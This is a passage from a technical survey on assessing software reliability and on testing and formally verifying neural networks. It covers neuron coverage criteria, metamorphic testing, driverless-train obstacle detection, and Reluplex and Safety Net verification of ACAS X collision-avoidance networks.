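Bayesian calculations normally require an assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can do honestly. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the method then takes the most pessimistic result from all the starting distributions that fit those beliefs.

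In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) apply this to two channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000. The assessor is 90% sure that the channels fail together no more often than independent channels would. Before any testing, the pessimistic estimate of the system's probability of failure on demand is about 10^-4. After 2,000 demands without a failure, it falls to about 2 × 10^-5. An assessor who knew nothing about the channels and treated every failure probability as equally likely would estimate 5 × 10^-4 from the same tests.

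This is a useful improvement, but it depends heavily on the 10% figure for doubt. Littlewood and Povyakalo also consider a claim of 10^-6 for channels with failure probabilities of 10^-4 and 10^-3. An assessor with 10% doubt needs 43,667 failure-free demands, while one with 1% doubt needs only 1,055. The second assessor's estimate was already about 1.1 × 10^-6 before the first test, so most of the confidence was there from the start, as in the 1993 example. The calculation also treats the two channels' failure probabilities as known, although Littlewood and Povyakalo describe a way to relax this assumption.

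Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, also drops the assumption that tests are independent, and warns that ignoring even slight correlations can, in the worst case, make a claim dangerously optimistic. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future, which is often what an operator most wants to know.

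*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an autonomous vehicle that has driven safely in one area and then moves to a related one. The method counts the earlier driving at a reduced weight and adds it to the evidence from the new area. This can reduce the testing needed there, provided someone can justify the weight.

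## Attempts to measure test coverage for image-recognition networks

Developers of airliner software use structural coverage to find code that their tests have missed. They would learn almost nothing from it about a neural network, because the program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and every image passes through the same lines. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tried ten randomly chosen inputs on each of 15 networks. Those ten were enough to execute every line of code, and for most of the networks a single input was enough.

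The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which a coverage tool treats as data. A well-trained network and one with random weights can run the same code, so both would score 100%.

This is awkward for car makers, because their safety standard, ISO 26262, calls for code inspections and coverage measurements. After holding workshops with automotive experts in Sweden, Borg, Englund and colleagues concluded in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019) that the standard largely conflicts with the nature of neural networks. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure how much of the network itself the tests exercise.

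### Why a correct answer proves little about similar images

An adversarial example is a slightly altered image that a network gets wrong. To make one, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's confidence in the right answer. The attacker then adjusts the pixels to lower that confidence, keeping the changes small, and repeats the process until the network's answer changes.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues used two standard attacks of this kind on eight networks. On average, the networks got 65% of the altered images wrong. Developers can make a network more resistant by including such images in its training. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The best networks score nearly 100% on the same set without an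 attack.

Accuracy can also drop on ordinary photographs that nobody has altered to cause mistakes. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare networks. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs.

Engstrom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that the new photographs were harder than Recht's team had intended, which accounted for about 8 points of the average 12-point drop. More varied training data also reduces the drop. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, lost about 6 points on the new set, while a conventional network with the same original score lost about 12. Even so, a small difference in how people choose the photographs can lower accuracy by several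 points.

Dusk, rain and dirt on the lens cause much larger differences in a car's camera images. In one of Pei and colleagues' examples, a steering network correctly turned left on a bend, but turned right, towards the guardrail, when they darkened the image slightly.

### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. A neuron is one of the units in a layer, and its output is a weighted sum of its inputs after the non-linear step. It is active if this output exceeds a threshold t, which the tester chooses. For a set of tests,

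neuron coverage = (number of neurons active in at least one test) ÷ (total number of neurons)

(The formula printed in the paper seems to require a neuron to be active in every test, but the experiments count one test as enough.)

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the network version of statement coverage. The idea is that different neurons respond to different features, so a test that activates new neurons probably exercises new behaviour. Pei and colleagues checked this on a network that reads handwritten digits. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 of some 84 active neurons, while images of different digits shared about 46. Neuron coverage was much harder to achieve than code coverage. Ten random photographs covered at most 1.5% of the neurons in any of the three ImageNet networks, at a threshold of 0.75.

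*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows how the count works using a small network with two inputs, p and q, and six neurons in two layers. The network replaces any negative result with zero.

A = 4p + q, B = −2q, C = q − p

D = 2A − 7B + C, E = 3A + 6B − 5C, F = −A + 4B + 9C

To turn this into a test, suppose the network raises an alarm if F is greater than E, and that it should raise one whenever q is positive.

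| p, q | A | B | C | D | E | F | Alarm? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 0, −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 | No | Yes |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | No | **No** |

With a threshold of 0, the first two tests together activate all six neurons, giving 100% neuron coverage, and both pass. The third input gives the wrong answer but activates only A, D and E, which the earlier tests already covered, so a tester guided by coverage would have no reason to try it.

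The result also depends on the threshold. If the tester raises it to 5, the same two tests cover only E and F, or 33%. (In practice, testers often scale each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 before applying the threshold.)

### Finer criteria

Later criteria make full coverage harder to reach. For k-multisection coverage, as *TensorFuzz* (2018) explains, testers divide the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into k sections and count how many sections the tests reach. If D ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, the first two tests in the table reach two of its five sections.

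Boundary coverage counts neuron outputs outside the range seen in training. Top-k coverage counts the neurons that were among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC, the strictest coverage criterion for airliner software. In one version, the tester needs two inputs between which only one neuron in a layer switches on or off, and a chosen neuron in the next layer switches too. For example, changing the second test from 0 and −1 to 0.1 and −0.01 switches on A and D while leaving B on and C off, so the original and changed inputs together cover the pair A and D.

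*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that measures six of these criteria. The researchers tried it on image classifiers and on a network for taxiing aircraft. Such tools make coverage easy to report, but high coverage is useful only if the tests that achieve it find more faults.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

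Pei and colleagues used neuron coverage to create tests as well as to measure them. Their program starts with an image that several networks classify in the same way. It then alters the image to lower one network's confidence in that answer while keeping the others confident. At the same time, it tries to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. If the networks then disagree, at least one is wrong, so nobody has to label the new image.

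This search worked well. Starting from 2,000 images and changing only the brightness, it found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for each ImageNet network. But coverage deserves little of the credit for that number. In one trial on handwritten digits, adding the coverage goal reduced the disagreements from 871 to 776, although the altered images differed more from the originals. Pei and colleagues valued this variety because many disagreements may have the same cause. (Comparing networks also misses any mistake they all share, as with the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.)

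Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link between coverage and faults directly, using six image classifiers and two steering networks. They modified the two standard attacks by adding a term that rewards spreading activity evenly across a layer's neurons, which tends to raise coverage. By varying the weight on this term, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, with every class equally represented at the start.

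| Weight on spreading activity | Average share of altered images the networks got wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 35% |

Part of this fall is unsurprising, because a search with two goals usually does worse on each. The correlations are better evidence. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared coverage with the share of errors for 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, using four thresholds. They found a strong positive correlation (0.7 or more) in only two combinations and a negative correlation in 33.

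Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural, and it could skew the networks' output towards a few answers. In one experiment on digits, the altered images raised coverage by about 40%, but the network classified 45% of them as an 8. Such a test suite exercises less of the network's range of answers despite its higher coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that testers should not make neuron coverage their main goal, though they do not conclude that it is useless. Their study is limited because it counts only errors caused by attacks, while a network in a car will mostly make mistakes on images that nobody has tampered with.

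Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 19 empirical studies of coverage, and the results were mostly discouraging. One study found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and errors on natural images. Others found that coverage was only weakly linked to a network's robustness and had no strong positive link to its fairness. Neuron coverage did rise as a test suite included more classes of object, especially when it had few to begin with. This could help a tester notice that a suite contains no bicycles, but checking a list of the labels would be easier.

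*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers a convincing explanation for why early work suggested that high coverage finds faults. Adversarial examples turn up throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, so a search designed to cause errors will find them almost anywhere. The faults were found because of the search, not because coverage was high. Consistent with this, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison and found that retraining on coverage-raising tests was no better than retraining on ordinary adversarial examples.

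### The defenders' reply

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) accepted much of this criticism but blamed the use of individual neurons as the unit of coverage. Unlike a line of code that doesn't run, an "inactive" neuron can still affect the answer. Neurons in a layer also work together, so two test suites can activate the same neurons in very different combinations.

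Yuan and colleagues' alternative, neural coverage (NLC), measures how widely a whole layer's outputs vary. The tester calculates the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is how far their outputs rise and fall together. For a neuron paired with itself, this is its variance. The layer's score is the average absolute value of these numbers, and the network's score is the sum over its layers. The tester does not have to choose a threshold. Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC tracked the diversity of test suites and guided searches to more varied errors.

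Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, replied that this variance-based measure does not really measure coverage, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose a neuron gives +10 and −10 in two tests, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still included.

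Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by keeping only tests that raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the +5 and −5 tests come first, the tester keeps all four and ends with a score of 62.5. In the other order, the tester keeps two and ends with 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test set 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest.

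NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. In every network measured, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the score, which defeats the purpose of measuring all the layers.

Kim and colleagues also questioned how Yuan's team had judged success. Yuan's team had assumed that a test suite becomes weaker when its images are given small adversarial changes that don't alter the network's answer. Kim and colleagues tried both the altered and original images on 101 networks with deliberately introduced faults. The altered images exposed 46 of these networks and the originals 44. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result undermines the assumption that they are worse.

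These objections seem decisive against using NLC as an acceptance criterion. They are weaker against using it to search for new tests, where a score only has to guide the search in a useful direction. Kim and colleagues agree that it could still help there, and they recommend judging any future measure by whether it responds to real or deliberately introduced faults. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) applies the older criteria to language models.

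### Checking answers without knowing them

Coverage does not solve the oracle problem either. A tester who has produced 10,000 new road images still needs to know the right steering angle for each. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking whether the answers to related inputs have the expected relationship. For example, someone who does not know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program gives the same value for 1.3 and for π − 1.3.

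To test a steering network, the tester can take a photograph of a road, darken it or add rain, and require the network to give nearly the same steering angle for both versions. Suppose the network steers 5 degrees left on the original and the tester allows a difference of 2 degrees. The network passes if it steers 6 degrees left in the rain, but fails if it steers 4 degrees right. After a failure, the tester knows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, without having had to label either image.

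DeepTest, from 2018, applied this idea to driving networks and used neuron coverage to choose the transformations. DeepRoad, from the same year, used a second neural network to turn ordinary road scenes into snowy or rainy ones.

The method cannot catch a network that is consistently wrong. If the road bends right and the network steers 5 degrees left in both sun and rain, it passes. The relation must also be true. Shifting the image sideways, for example, makes the car appear to be in a different part of its lane, so the correct angle may change. A transformation can even destroy the information the network needs. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that DeepTest and DeepXplore had turned many road scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angles as the right answers. Nobody could steer from such an image, so failing on it is not evidence of a fault in the network.

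Guo and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues that compared test coverage with how often networks violated metamorphic relations. Some coverage criteria correlated with the violations, but the correlations changed with the dataset, the number of tests and the relation used, so a tester could not rely on them for a new network.

### Equivalence classes for driverless freight trains

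Even a high coverage percentage does not measure how often a network fails. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to estimate this rate for a network that detects obstacles in front of a driverless freight train. Driverless metros have run for years on closed tracks, but a freight line is open to people, animals and fallen trees.

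Peleska and colleagues control the train's speed and brakes with conventional software, which engineers can approve under existing railway standards. They use a neural network only for obstacle detection, and they apply ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous systems, to that part.

One method starts with a mathematical analysis of the trained network, which divides the possible images into equivalence classes. Statistical tests based on these classes then estimate the remaining probability of error, with an upper confidence limit. The hope is that grouping inputs will work for these networks as it does for conventional software.

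The small network above shows why such classes can exist. As long as the same neurons stay active, E and F are fixed weighted sums of p and q. If two inputs activate the same neurons and both raise the alarm, so does every input on the straight line between them. A tester can therefore interpolate between test results, which is normally impossible with software.

Grouping images by which neurons they activate can create too many groups to test. Six neurons allow at most 64 combinations of active and inactive states. The smallest ImageNet network in Pei and colleagues' study had 14,888 neurons, which allow up to about 10^4,482 combinations. Most of these may never occur, but testers still could not try one image from each of the rest. They need broader groups, and must justify treating the images in each group alike.

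The tests must also include rare classes of scene. If one class makes up one image in 10,000, then by the formula for failure-free tests, testers need 46,050 random images for a 99% chance of including it at least once. A single example gives little information about how often the network gets such scenes wrong.

As with random tests of reactor software, the estimate is valid only if the inputs are realistic, the expected answers are correct and the system does not change. A sample taken in summer may contain too little snow, and retraining changes the network's weights and can change its classes.

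Peleska and colleagues add an assumption about independence in their safety calculation for the whole train. They combine three detection modules, each with two channels, and let the train continue normally only if all three agree. With cameras alone, they calculate fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours for trains at up to 120 kilometres an hour. They set that limit because they found no reliable published failure figures for camera-based detection on faster trains.

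Like separately written programs, the modules can fail together on hard inputs. If one obstacle in 10,000 is in fog so thick that no camera can detect it, the system misses at least one in 10,000, however well the networks perform in clear weather. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of sensor, such as radar, which fog affects much less than it affects cameras. Engineers would still need to test the sensors together in bad weather to measure how often they miss the same obstacle.

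## Collision-avoidance networks: proof and exhaustive checking

Some experimental networks for preventing mid-air collisions are much easier to check than networks that interpret camera images, because nobody can list every possible image or give the right answer for each one. The collision-avoidance networks take only a few numbers as inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and engineers already have a table of the intended answers. Researchers have proved how some of these networks behave over whole ranges of inputs, and have compared others with every entry in the table.

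### A table too large for the aircraft

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its planned successor is a family of systems called ACAS X. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives vertical instructions, known as advisories. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, adds horizontal ones.

Before any flight, engineers model how two aircraft might move and set penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts. A program scores each possible advisory in each situation and stores the scores in a table. In flight, the computer looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

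The full set of scores takes up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a German Aerospace Center study by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026). Engineers have cut the size of the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeds 2 GB and would need at least 4 GB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB.

A neural network can store roughly the same information in much less space. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype of ACAS Xu in which 45 small networks, taking up less than 3 MB, replaced the 2 GB table.

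The table is a complete specification, which learned components rarely have. It gives the intended advisory at every point it lists, so it also serves as the test oracle. But it lists only selected distances, angles and speeds, while a network accepts any value and can give the wrong advisory between two points where it is right. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for a network, because no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the points tested.

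### A proof by hand

Formal verification can cover the values in between. Suppose an invented network receives x, the other aircraft's sideways position in miles, with negative numbers for the left. It calculates a warning score in three steps:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

score = 1 − a − b

The score must be at least 0.4 whenever the other aircraft is within half a mile on either side, so x runs from −0.5 to 0.5.

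The first two steps are rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that replace negative values with zero. A ReLU is active if it passes its input through and inactive if it outputs zero, so two units give four cases. In each case, the score is a straight-line function of x, so its lowest value must be at one end of the range.

| Unit a | Unit b | Possible values of x | Score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
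| Active | Inactive | 0 to 0.5 | 1 − x | 0.5 |
| Inactive | Active | −0.5 to 0 | 1 + x | 0.5 |
| Active | Active | Only 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | Only 0 | 1 | 1 |

The score never falls below 0.5, so the requirement holds for every position in the range, although there are infinitely many.

If training had instead produced a score of 1 − a − 2b, the score in the second case would be 1 + 2x, which drops to 0 at the left edge. A verification program would report a counterexample, such as x = −0.4, where the score is only 0.2. A tester who tried 0, 0.25 and 0.5 would have missed the fault.

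The number of cases doubles with each unit. Each of the 45 prototype networks has 300 units, which give about 2 × 10^90 cases.

### Reluplex and the ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote a program, also called Reluplex, that avoids examining most of the cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to find values that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. The user asks it for an input that would violate the property. Reluplex starts with trial values that may break some of the network's rules, for example by giving a unit an output that does not match its input, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs to that unit have failed to resolve it.

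The program also calculates limits on each unit's input. If the input must be positive, the unit must be active, and the program doesn't need to split it. On the collision-avoidance networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. If Reluplex finds values that satisfy every constraint, they form a counterexample. If it rules out every case, it has proved the property.

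Each prototype network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A separate network handles each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

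Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The times below are totals for the networks on which the program finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit (low is good) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
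| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| 4. If the intruder is straight ahead, moving away but slower, the advisory is never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
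| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| 9. If the intruder is near, the advisory is "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. If the intruder is far away, the advisory is "clear", even after a strong turn | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

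The two properties were false for different reasons. For property 8, the network's output differed from the table's, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. For property 2, they decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, since the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The mistake was in the property, and only someone who understood the system could recognise that.

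The proofs were a real advance. Katz and colleagues also gave eight simpler problems to five general-purpose solvers, and none solved more than three with a limit of four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

But each property covers only part of the input space. Property 3, for example, applies to intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. Ten such properties leave most of the table unchecked. Reluplex also rounds its calculations to save time. It monitors the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

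### Why some proofs take so long

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by showing that a network can represent 3-SAT. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "x or y or not z". Solving it means choosing values that make every clause true.

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then evaluate the clause:

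1 − max(0, 1 − (x + y + (1 − z)))

This gives 0 if x and y are false and z is true, and 1 otherwise. A network can evaluate n clauses in this way and add up the results. Its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could always tell whether the output can reach n could solve any such puzzle. (The full proof adds units that keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

One run of the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but finding one, or proving that none exists, can be very hard. No known algorithm is fast on every NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists think none exists. This concerns the worst case, and a particular small network may be easy to verify.

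### Bounds and branches

Many later tools start by calculating limits on the network's output. In the invented network, a and b each lie between 0 and 0.5, so the score is at least 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This limit is correct but too low to prove that the score is at least 0.4, because the calculation allows a and b to both be 0.5, although the other aircraft cannot be on both sides at once.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a better method, which bounds each ReLU with straight lines. Over this range, a is at most 0.25 + 0.5x and b is at most 0.25 − 0.5x. The x terms cancel when we add these limits, so a + b is at most 0.5. The score is therefore at least 0.5, which proves the requirement without any splitting.

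In larger networks the lines are often too loose, so the tools combine them with branch-and-bound. If the limits are inconclusive, the tool splits the problem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or treating a unit as active in one half and inactive in the other. It then calculates new limits for each half. Splitting the invented network's input range at x = 0 makes even the first, cruder method work, because b is 0 in the right half and a is 0 in the left.

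A bounding method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and incomplete if it sometimes fails to prove a true one. Branch-and-bound can settle every case for a ReLU network with enough splitting, but this may take far too long.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results, which the organisers presented in July, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They ran 13 tools on 3,618 problems, using cloud computers of equal cost. α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, came first. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. PyRAT, from the French research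 organisation CEA-List, came third.

The prototype ACAS Xu networks are still among the test problems. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property, some of which originally took days or never finished. They chose this limit to keep the total time under six hours, so some combinations may still take longer to solve.

A tool gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers usually do not know the right answer beforehand, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a working counterexample. This check would miss a mistake that all the tools shared, so the competition includes some networks with counterexamples planted where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them.

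Many of the tools' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round each result. If two advisories have almost equal scores, rounding could change which one is chosen. This year the organisers tightened their rules for checking counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

### How many inputs are unsafe?

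Engineers cannot tell from a counterexample how common the failures are. In the faulty version of the invented network, the score is too low from x = −0.5 to −0.3, which is 20% of the range. A fault that affected a millionth of the range would produce the same verdict, "false".

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) measure this share by repeatedly splitting the range until every piece is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. They prove that computing the exact count is a #P-complete problem, a kind thought to be even harder than NP-complete problems, and they offer a faster, approximate method.

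A later paper by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, uses random samples to find regions that are probably safe. Its guarantee uses the same formula as failure-free testing of reactor software, so 4,603 safe results from a region give 99% confidence that at least 99.9% of it is safe, which falls well short of a proof that all of it is.

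### Checking every point in the table

Engineers can run the network on every point if it has few inputs and the table is small enough. Christensen and colleagues did this for two simplified, open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes.

The horizontal system has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous advisories. Each network takes 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, which makes 53,792 points. The vertical system has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each takes 65 relative altitudes, 39 vertical speeds for each aircraft and 41 time values, which makes 4,053,465 points.

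Christensen and colleagues trained the networks on all these points and tested them on the same points, since the aim was to memorise the table. Normally, testing on the training data would be a serious mistake, because a network can memorise that data and still fail on anything new.

Wherever a network gave the wrong advisory, they stored the right one in a correcting table. In use, the system checks the table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. They call the combination a Safety Net. The retrieval rate is the share of points that the network gets right by itself.

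| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points checked in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Average retrieval rate | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correcting tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A mebibyte, or MiB, is about 5% larger than a megabyte.)

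These rates imply about 7,500 wrong answers in the horizontal system and about 810,000 in the vertical one. Christensen and colleagues had chosen the designs by training networks of many sizes, five times each. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best, and larger ones brought little improvement.

The horizontal networks had difficulty with angles. Bearings of −180 and 180 degrees both mean directly behind, but a network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of the scale. Christensen and colleagues suggest using the sine and cosine of each angle instead, because these are the same for both bearings.

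A workstation's main processor computed an advisory in about 20 microseconds in the horizontal system and 46 in the vertical one. An aircraft computer would be slower, but ACAS X needs only about one advisory a second. The workstation would take about half an hour to go through all 38.6 million points once.

### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues describe the result as 100% correct across the whole grid, and argue that it meets several of EASA's objectives for learned components. The 100% figure is true by construction, because the correcting table contains all the network's mistakes. Even a network with random weights would give a fully correct system. Better training saves memory but does not make the combined system more correct.

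The guarantee covers only the grid points. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest point before choosing an advisory. The horizontal grid has a bearing every 9 degrees, so rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 40,000 feet away, a shift of 4.5 degrees is a sideways error of about 3,100 feet.

The original table-based systems instead interpolate the scores between grid points and give the advice with the highest score. Suppose that "clear" scores 10 and "weak left" scores 4 at one grid point, while at the next point "clear" scores 0 and "weak left" scores 8. At 45% of the way between them, the interpolated scores are 5.5 for "clear" and 5.8 for "weak left", so the original system would advise "weak left". The Safety Net would round to the first point and advise "clear". The two systems can therefore agree at every grid point and still give different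 advice in flight.

The simplified systems also leave out a lot. The horizontal one assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid would have about 1.2 billion points per network for the full horizontal system, roughly 10,000 times as many as for the simplified one, and 130 million for the full vertical system, about 32 times as many.

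Running time would probably not prevent an exhaustive check at that scale. At 20 microseconds a point, 1.2 billion points would take less than seven hours, although the larger networks needed would be slower. Memory is the bigger problem. If the networks were still wrong at 0.35% of points, each correcting table would have about 4.2 million entries. Each entry holds five input values and an advisory, which take 21 bytes in a compact format, so 40 tables would need about 3.5 GB, far more than the 512 MB available.

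Even the memory savings reported for the simplified systems are doubtful. Christensen and colleagues compare their Safety Nets with the 4 GiB needed for the real ACAS X table, which makes the horizontal system about 860 times smaller and the vertical one 18 times smaller. But the simplified systems have far fewer points than the real table. A plain list with one byte for the advisory at each point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, in each case less than the corresponding Safety Net. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte of the plain list would reduce it to about 17 MiB. Christensen and colleagues show that engineers can check a learned component exhaustively, but they have not yet shown that the network is worth using.

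A network's agreement with the table does not prove that the table is safe. The table depends on assumptions about how aircraft move and on penalties that engineers chose, and a network that copies it perfectly will also copy any mistakes. Similarly, the 737 MAX's MCAS software met its written requirements but was still unsafe.

Addressing this requires analysing what happens after each advisory, as the aircraft turn and the system issues the next one. Katz and colleagues left this open for their networks. They suggested building on earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues, who had looked for situations in which an ACAS X table could not lead to a collision. In 2019 Julian and Kochenderfer proved some collision-avoidance properties of this kind for earlier networks in the two simplified systems. Such a proof still depends on its model of how the aircraft and pilots respond.

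### An earlier version that covered the gaps

The first Safety Net, which Damour and colleagues published in 2021, did cover the values between grid points. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the method divided the input space into 304,000 boxes, with edges at the values listed in the table. For each box, verification tools tried to prove that every advisory the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. A fast bounding tool checked the boxes first, then Reluplex and another solver examined those it could not settle. Any box without a proof went into the correcting table.

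This guarantee is stronger because real aircraft do not stay on grid points. But the study covered only one pair of speeds and one value of the time input, zero. Its networks were also much larger, at 122 to 218 MB, though the correcting tables took up only 162 and 39 kB.

Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee to continuous ranges for future work. This looks feasible for the horizontal system, whose grid forms 49,600 boxes per network, or about two million in all. That is less than seven times as many as in 2021, and verification tools have improved since then. The full ACAS Xu would be much harder, because adding the two speeds makes each box five-dimensional and greatly increases the number of boxes.

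### Why this does not work for camera images

A Safety Net needs a list of all the inputs and the right answer for each, and neither exists for a camera. A correcting table would also be of little use, because a camera almost never records exactly the same image twice.

For images, formal verification can usually prove only that small changes to a chosen picture will not alter the network's answer. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks trained to make such proofs easier. The network with the most proofs classified 83.5% of the small CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and for 66.0% the verifier could also prove that the answer would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. For changes of up to 8, which are still far smaller than those caused by rain or dusk, the best network classified 57.2% correctly and had proofs for 35.5%.

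Other benchmarks use changes that could happen to a real camera, but these changes are also tiny. In one, an indoor robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

Researchers can reduce the number of inputs by adding a network that generates the images. In another benchmark, one network generates an image of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, including the vehicle's distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. A verifier then needs to cover only ranges of those five numbers, much as it does for ACAS Xu. However, the proof applies only to images that the first network can generate, which won't include everything found on a real road.

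## European aviation rules for machine-learned components

Safety Nets cannot handle a network that looks for runways in camera images. Tracing requirements to lines of code, as DO-178C mandates, does not work for such a network either. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee drafting an industry standard for learned components, explains that engineers still decide what a network is for, but a machine produces the detailed design, and nobody can trace the network's weights back to a requirement.

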